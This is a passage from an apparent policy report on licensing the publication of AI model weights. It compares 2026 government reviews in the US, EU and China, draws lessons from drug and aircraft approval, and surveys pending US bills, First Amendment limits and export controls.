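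Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China's experience as evidence that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving AI industry. Companies there have released competitive models despite compulsory tests. But those tests check whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers, which is quicker than measuring what a skilled attacker could make a model do, so China's experience is weaker evidence of how burdensome worst-case testing would be.

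### How the reviews compare with approval

| Review | Ban until approval | Required evidence | Published standard | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US June order and August framework | No | None, because participation is voluntary | No. The threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Yes, but only after release | Not specified in advance | None for judging when the models were safe enough | Limited under export law. Anthropic negotiated instead |
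| GPT-5.6 preview | In practice, though formally a request | Extra government tests | No | No formal decision to appeal against |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | No | Tests, risk assessment and documentation | Yes, but without numerical pass marks | Yes, in the EU courts |
| Chinese filing | Yes for many public services, but apparently not for weights alone | Security assessment and test results | Yes, including numerical pass marks | In principle, under general administrative law |

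When the US government reviewed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, it could stop or delay their release, as under an approval regime. But unlike applicants under such a regime, neither company could read beforehand what it had to prove. Anthropic at least had a written order, while OpenAI had only a request and a phone call, which are harder to challenge because the company can be said to have agreed.

US export law also makes the government's decisions hard to challenge. Companies can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider some decisions, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual route for challenging a federal agency in court. An appeal would also have to be fast to be useful. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

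For open weights, the lack of a government decision before release matters more than the weak appeal rights, because a regulator can't retrieve the copies later. The August framework reportedly exempts open models, the Chinese filing requirement applies to services rather than weights, and the European Commission doesn't have to approve a model before its developer publishes it. A developer can therefore comply with all three and still decide alone whether to release the weights.

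## Whether publishing weights should require a licence

None of the government reviews of 2026 requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. A licensing law would, and could make permission depend on test results, as drug law does. Some developers once asked for such a law. The AI Now Institute quotes Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, in which he proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release.

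### The case for a licence

Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they had to learn it before they could sell them. The AI Now Institute takes this point from Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised its study of the FDA, and sees a parallel with AI companies, which disclose little about how their systems work. A licence could force developers to produce similar evidence about open weights. Developers rarely volunteer this evidence, and only one of the 37 model families in the RAND review met all four of the review's testing standards.

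AI Now also wants regulators to ask for evidence of benefits. The FDA can judge whether a drug's side effects are acceptable only because the company has to show that the drug works. A developer applying to publish weights might likewise have to show who needs their own copy of the model and why hosted access would not be enough. For example, a hospital might need its own copy because it can't send patient records to another company.

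A licence would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to persuade the regulator before publishing the weights. Today, someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to publish has to argue this without the developer's full test results, and often after the weights are out. For gpt-oss, a regulator could have demanded the threshold for "High" biological risk that OpenAI did not share with METR.

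Careful developers are at a disadvantage when caution is voluntary. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice, and within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A licensing law would impose the same wait on every developer it covered. Fines alone may not make developers wait, because rich technology companies often treat them as a budget item, according to AI Now.

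However, developers that publish weights may have less incentive to cooperate with a regulator than drug companies do. Drug companies want the regulator's goodwill because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, new drugs earn more than old ones, partly thanks to patents. A developer that gives its weights away loses little revenue if the regulator refuses, since it can still sell hosted access. It might stop publishing weights rather than pay for better tests.

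### Where approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell asked what makes approval work for drugs and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions. They concluded that it may not meet them yet, but they did not call approval impossible.

One difficulty is defining the product. The FDA approves a particular molecule, and thousands of patients' experience with it adds to the evidence about that same molecule. But people can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks, so it is unclear whether the modified model needs its own approval. With open weights, the number of modified models quickly becomes unmanageable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. A regulator would need about 3,000 years to review them at the pace of the FDA, which approves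 about 50 drugs with new active ingredients a year.

A workable licence would therefore have to cover the original weights and account for what people could turn them into. The application would then depend mainly on worst-case testing, which would leave the regulator uncertain about the effects of future modifications.

The right moment for approval is unclear too. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without endangering many people, but thieves can steal a model that its developer has decided not to publish. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs should need approval as well.

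Regulators also know much less about the possible harms. They can describe some dangers from AI but can't assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. Other dangers may not have occurred to anyone, and testing helps little with these because testers look for what they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, US regulators stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe.

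Because a published model can help someone attack people in another country, international agreement would matter more for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell do not think countries must compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators, for example, used to be less strict than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standard.

A regulator also has to find out whether developers are obeying the law. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and ethics boards, so a company can hardly run one in secret. An AI developer can test its model privately, or skip the tests. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need big data centres, whose owners could report them. But checking what happens inside a developer requires many staff. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has nearly that many.

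### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome some of these problems by starting with lighter rules and learning from them. Drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but not block a drug before it went on sale. Approval came later, helped by advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could start by requiring developers to register models and report test results and accidents. That experience could help them decide which models to cover and settle on standard tests.

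The weakness of this plan, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harm might happen while regulators are still learning. This is especially serious for open weights, because a regulator that learned from a bad release could apply the lesson only to the next model, whereas officials enforcing the 1906 law could take a bad drug off the shelves.

The AI Now Institute doubts that FDA-style approval suits general-purpose models. It thinks approval works best for finished applications, because a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for one stated use, but nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. For these models, AI Now would at least require clear documentation that covers the training data. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide than drug regulation.

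Regulating applications makes sense for faulty products, such as a diagnostic tool that misses tumours. It does little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model to attack a hospital won't apply for approval. Any approval rule meant to prevent such misuse has to apply to the weights, even though they are harder to assess than applications.

### The case against

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opponents of licensing quoted by the AI Now Institute, call it a recipe for "technological stagnation". Nobody gets the benefits of having a model's weights while a regulator reviews it, and if the regulator wrongly refuses a licence, people may never get them. The regulator also has a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an attack that uses an approved model but will probably never hear about the useful things people would have done with a rejected one.

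Licensing can also protect large firms from competition. If the required tests cost $10 million, they add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop and double the cost of one that took $10 million. AI Now regards the FDA as a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. It also asks whether a licensing scheme that Microsoft lobbied for would favour companies already in the market. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may even depend on there being fairly few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. If so, a licence would work best in the concentrated market that supporters of open weights want to avoid.

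Research could suffer as well. Many academics who modify and publish open-weight models have neither the money nor the legal staff to apply for a licence. A law could exempt research, but letting researchers download the weights would risk another leak like LLaMA's, and giving them hosted access instead would let the developer decide who can study the model.

A weak or compromised regulator might impose these burdens without making anyone much safer. The FDA gets part of its budget from fees that drug companies pay for reviews. The fees pay for enough reviewers, but AI Now objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies it regulates. People also move between the FDA and the industry. An AI regulator would face the same pressures, and the US government's centre for testing AI models has only $10 million a year. Opponents of licensing also object on free-speech grounds.

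### What the record of approval shows

The best-known estimate of what drug approval costs is from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 studied the 1962 law that made American companies prove their drugs were effective. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would.

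The law probably did not cause the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no similar law for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is still a large effect, and these figures exclude patients who died waiting for a good drug.

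Later evidence also suggests that delaying drug approval does substantial harm. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved under this system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000.

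These studies are evidence against a slow licence for weights, but they probably overstate the harm it would do. Most patients can't get a drug at all until the FDA approves it. People waiting for a licensing decision on weights could still use the hosted model, as Z.ai's customers did in August 2026, so they would lose only the extra benefit of having their own copy. That can be most of the benefit for users who need privacy or have no reliable internet connection, but for many others the only extra benefit is a lower price.

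Faster review can also make approvals less safe. Carpenter and other colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's larger study in 2012 found the same pattern, including more withdrawals and severe warnings. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and turn out to be riskier, which could explain part of the pattern. But approvals clustered just before the deadlines, so the deadlines clearly affected when reviewers decided.

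A deadline for reviewing weights could have the same effect, with worse consequences, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A licensing law should therefore let the regulator extend the deadline when it has a specific unanswered question about a dangerous ability, and require the regulator to explain the extension publicly.

Approval can also fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the applicant. The FAA let Boeing's own engineers do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. The design included software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing judged that pilots would handle such a malfunction and did not classify it as catastrophic, so the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe did not block the design. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but key FAA staff did not fully understand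 the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA also failed to use its power over the aircraft in time. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash.

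Regulators don't always enforce the conditions they attach to an approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies, but had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. A regulator that approved weights on condition that the developer run more tests could do even less if the developer broke that promise, because it could not withdraw the published weights.

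### A licence for the most dangerous weights

This record supports a narrow licence better than a general one. A law could require approval to publish a model's weights only if worst-case testing showed that the model would add substantially to the dangerous abilities people can already download. Most small developers and academics would never have to apply. The regulator would get few enough applications to run important tests itself, instead of relying on the developer as the FAA relied on Boeing.

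A licensing system would still need a way to decide which models to test. Training compute is an easy first filter, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about a third of the EU's threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to require tests of models below the threshold that looked dangerous. It would also need a published standard, because without one officials could delay a model indefinitely or approve it because its developer had influence. No government yet has both such a standard and enough qualified testers. This is a good reason to build up the testers before passing the law, but a weaker reason to let developers publish the most capable weights without review in the meantime.

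### The US proposals

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main proposals differ in what would trigger government action, who would decide and what standard they would apply.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Release of one of the most capable models | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Whether the model is unsafe, not yet defined publicly | Could stop publication, if the final text covers weights |
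| FRONTIER Act | Evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | A present or impending risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | New risk report at publication, and possible emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Evidence of an imminent risk from one of three listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Similar levels of harm | Could stop publication if the judge acts in time |
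| 2025 evaluation bill | Deployment of a covered model | The Energy Department runs the tests | Compliance with the testing programme | Explicitly covers open-source release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Whether a system has those traits | No lawful new weights for banned systems |
| Manhattan Institute plan | A developer claims protection from antitrust law | Independent evaluators | Passing a risk evaluation | More releases, on a schedule |

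None of these is a full approval regime for weights. Under the Senate, FRONTIER and Anthropic proposals, a developer could publish unless the government stopped it. The government would therefore have to notice the danger and act before the upload.

### The Senate draft

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent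 harm.

If the government could demand that proof before publication, the draft would be closer to product approval than most of the other proposals. But the senators had not published any text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether publishing a model's weights would count as a separate release from offering it as a hosted service. The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

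The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would not require a licence for each model, but the largest developers would have to register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year.

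The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had offered a model through an API for six months would have to publish a new report describing its risk assessments and their results when it published the weights. This rule is sensible because publishing the weights removes the host's safeguards. But the developer could publish the report at the same time as the weights, which would give officials and outside experts no time to read it first.

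Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, which resembles the FDA's standard for drugs. They could recommend changes but not veto a release. A start-up that published an equally dangerous model would not need a verifier.

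The developer would choose its verifier, which could recreate the problem that the FAA had with Boeing. To limit this, the Commerce Department would check verifiers for conflicts of interest and could revoke their licences. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the verification idea and supports the bill, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat of losing a licence would provide some of that accountability, but people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

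The government's strongest power would be an emergency order, which the commerce secretary could use to restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

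Unlike in drug approval, the burden of proof would be on the government, and the secretary would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. But until the secretary issued a final order, a developer could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order might end before any judge could review it. The bill would at least make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export law instead if that risk was their reason for acting.

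An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones. This partly solves Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product. But an order binds only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them. It might stop a developer's partners from distributing modified copies, but it probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and acted alone.

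The word "imminent" could make it hard to use an order to stop the publication of weights. An attacker might need months to fine-tune a model, so an attack may not look imminent on the day of release, the last day when an order could keep the weights private. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and the government could argue that the risk is present as soon as the file is public, though a court might disagree. Fathom wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix gaps in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent.

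The computing threshold leaves another gap, because neither Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model nor DeepSeek-V3 reaches the required 10²⁶ training calculations. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models could fall outside the law.

States could not easily fill these gaps. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the state laws the bill is meant to override. The bill's text appears to stop states from requiring outside approval before a model is released if their purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. Congress would therefore be deciding against state licences for weights as well as a federal one.

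The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Anthropic's draft and the 2025 evaluation bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA, the draft uses nearly the same levels of harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

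Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains, and no other agency could stop one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this limit because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. The limit would also protect other developers from arbitrary orders.

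Involving a judge does little harm when the model is hosted, because the developer can still switch it off after the ruling. With open weights, a ruling can come too late within days, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The larger gpt-oss model drew over 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. If an evaluator finished its work on the day a similarly popular model came out and took the full 72 hours to report a danger, people could have downloaded the weights about 300,000 times before officials went to court. The draft would work better for open weights if it required developers to give notice before publishing and let a judge order a short pause while considering the evidence.

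Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. At the time, Anthropic had only pitched the draft to lawmakers.

A 2025 bill would give developers less freedom to release models before testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme at the Energy Department that would attack models and try to get around their safeguards. Developers could not deploy a covered model, including through open-source release, unless they complied, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The tests would provide the evidence that supporters of approval want. But developers would have to take part in the tests, not necessarily pass them, so the effect would depend on what officials could do with a bad result.

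### A ban, and a trade for more openness

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. Developers could not lawfully build the systems it covers, so they would have no weights to publish. The bill would also prohibit hosted versions that a developer could monitor and switch off, which makes it much broader than a licence requirement for publishing weights.

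The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a legal incentive for AI companies to publish more weights. The companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, they would get this protection if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

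Its main concern is Chinese competition. Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release weights too irregularly for anyone to plan around. It also admits that few models would be suitable, because each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals trying to copy the company's best work.

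This is the only one of these proposals that would require a model to pass an outside evaluation before its weights are released, though only for companies that accept the trade. A company that had promised a model by June would want the evaluators to finish by June, and the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that this pressure could undermine the evaluation. The plan would be safer if companies could meet a deadline by publishing an older or less capable model whenever the planned one failed. It is still a think tank's proposal, and no bill has been introduced to enact it.

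## Legal and practical limits on stopping publication

A US law that required a licence to publish weights could fail in court if judges treated it as censorship. Even if courts upheld the law, it would not bind developers in other countries, and Americans could still download their weights.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. It does not stop the FDA from keeping a drug off the market, because a drug is not speech. Model weights are harder to classify because they are both information that someone publishes and a working part of a machine.

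The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it for the source code and for a paper describing the algorithm. As Lawfare recounts, Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that the code and the paper were speech. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the source code was speech, because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. They did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, is also speech.

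Even that ruling is not binding, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide again.

Weights resemble object code more than source code. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks, and most people download weights to run the model. This is a good argument for treating weights as a tool. However, a Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it admits the point is contestable. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling need for each restriction and use the narrowest means available.

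Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to describe as one person communicating with another, because the chatbot can give an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject. Salib, a law professor, also denies that AI outputs are protected speech, but thinks they may get the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

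Courts may be able to treat model weights as both speech and a tool. In 2001 an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning could support requiring a licence to release weights if the licence depended on worst-case testing, but not if it depended on the model's political opinions.

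### What a licensing law would need

A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, instead of punishing them afterwards. US courts are especially suspicious of such rules because an official can silence someone by refusing permission or never answering. A requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights would therefore be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

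Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are, and argues that any law licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. This is prudent, because such a law would have a better chance of surviving a ruling that weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in 1965, in a case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them:

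- The government must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, instead of making the cinema prove that it is harmless.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief.
- The court must decide promptly.

Placing the burden of proof on the government would remove much of what makes a licence for weights attractive, because a doubtful case would end in publication. The law could still require developers to hand over their test results, so officials would have better evidence for their case than they have now. Courts might also require fewer safeguards if they saw the licence as a rule about what models do. Permits for events in public parks, for example, need only clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal.

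The time limits could also be tight. In 1971 the Supreme Court read deadlines into a law on imported obscene material, giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to decide it. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. A licensing law could deal with this by requiring developers to submit a model for testing some weeks before they apply to publish it. An open-ended power to extend the review would be harder to reconcile with such deadlines, so a judge should probably approve any long extension.

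In Bernstein's case in 1999, the judges objected that officials could delay an application indefinitely and that nobody could ask a court to review a refusal. If the Commerce Department used export law to stop an American developer from publishing weights, the developer could raise the same objection, since courts still can't review most export decisions in the usual way.

The government would have a stronger case for blocking the release of model weights because publication cannot be reversed. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to remove its files for 3D-printing a gun, which people had downloaded about 100,000 times in two days. An appeals court refused in 2016 to let the company repost the files while its lawsuit continued, partly because they would stay online even if the government later won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

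But the government's case weakens if the same information is available elsewhere. In 1979 a judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A developer could likewise argue that blocking the release of its weights achieves nothing if an equally capable foreign model is already online.

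### Export law and published weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to most countries. It excluded published weights, which under US export law are weights that the public can get and freely pass on. The Commerce Department, quoted in *The open weight paradox*, explained the exclusion by saying that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

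Under this exclusion, a developer with a model above the threshold could have published the weights for the whole world without a licence, but might have needed one to send them to ten vetted researchers in Brazil who had promised not to share them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule also gave other countries a reason to publish the weights of models they trained on US-controlled hardware, because it covered those models unless the weights were published.

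The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would not fully stop them from spreading, and that officials should instead assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release. This approach resembles staged release, except that officials would make the decision instead of the developer.

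Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but not on the file of a published model. They have to apply earlier, to the unpublished weights or the chips used to train the model, or later, to the computers that run the model.

The Commerce Department has moved further towards controlling chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports a rule requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 330 of them would take over nine months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training.

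Limits on access to chips can delay a dangerous model, but they don't stop its developer from publishing it, and they may even encourage publication. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as partly a response to its shortage of computing power. A company that can't get enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still let them run the model on their own chips.

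### A file that crosses borders

A drug regulator controls entry to its home market, and a foreign drug has to arrive as a physical product that customs officers can seize. By contrast, Kimi K3's model weights are a 1.56-terabyte file that would take about three and a half hours to download from anywhere in the world over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* observes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies since 2025. Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese release, so an American licence would do little about the most capable weights available today. It would matter more if an American developer wanted to publish a model well ahead of them, such as one at the level of Mythos 5.

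### China's policy on open weights

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (translation given in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Many observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against relying on one line. Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and he ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

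Earlier in July, China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. The options went as far as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging in which companies could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

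Webster is sure that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and concludes that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors online activity closely and the best models can need hardware costing millions of dollars. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change them.

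The proposal that followed on 16 October fits that prediction. The Commerce Ministry justified it partly by citing the risk that someone could use AI to attack critical infrastructure or core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

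| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Closed models above 10²⁶ training calculations | Models above 10²⁶ calculations or 2 trillion parameters, or in a global top ten |
| **Weights already public** | Not covered | Not covered |
| **New open release** | No licence needed | Apparently an export, but with a promised "automatic" licence |
| **Status** | Rescinded in May 2025 | Not final as of 20 November 2026, but companies already have to register exports |

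ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model met the computing threshold and only four met the size threshold. The four included Kimi K3 but none of Z.ai's models. GLM-5.3 would therefore have fallen below both thresholds, although Z.ai had delayed it because of its hacking ability. It might still have needed a licence because of its ranking, or under a separate entry for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The draft would also ban some exports outright, including certain tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

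The exclusion for technology that is already public gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk notes. This could speed up some of the risky releases the rule is intended to slow. Companies could also design a model to fall just short of 2 trillion parameters.

How much the draft would restrict open weights depends on the automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether they will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control open releases. The registration duty, which began on 16 October, offers some early evidence. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Six days is too short for serious worst-case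 testing, so officials were probably collecting information more than judging safety. They would still learn of a planned release while they could stop it, which no American rule currently ensures.

The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled on 20 November. A Chinese developer planning a release should therefore ask the ministry whether uploading the weights itself counts as an export.

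If China adopts a real review, American and Chinese rules together could cover most of the world's strongest models. That makes agreement between governments less hopeless than if dozens of countries could produce models this strong, though each government would have to trust the other not to approve its own companies' models too easily.

### US proposals to restrict Chinese models

American officials have considered keeping Chinese weights out. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Companies need a licence to export American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media's *Open vs.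 closed* (2026) reports that several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible.

An Entity List designation would be a poor way to stop downloads of a company's models, because it mainly restricts what Americans send to the company. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and Americans still use its models. Broader sanctions could restrict downloads, but Congress has barred presidents from using the main sanctions law to block imports of "informational materials", which might include weights.

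A ban would also be costly for American firms. A November report by the House China committee and Republicans on the homeland security committee found that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese. The report's figures, summarised by Uren (2026) in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, exclude companies that run the models on their own machines. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, so a ban might have to cover products with no Chinese name on them.

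Uren considered the same report vague about the security dangers. One of its main recommendations was for the United States to develop its own open-weight models. Nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against new restrictions on open weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. Many had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive also rejects a ban.

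### Countries that rely on open weights

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic pushed some foreign governments and companies towards models that Washington could not cut off. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls", according to an article in Lawfare. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open weights to American frontier models, at least on the margin.

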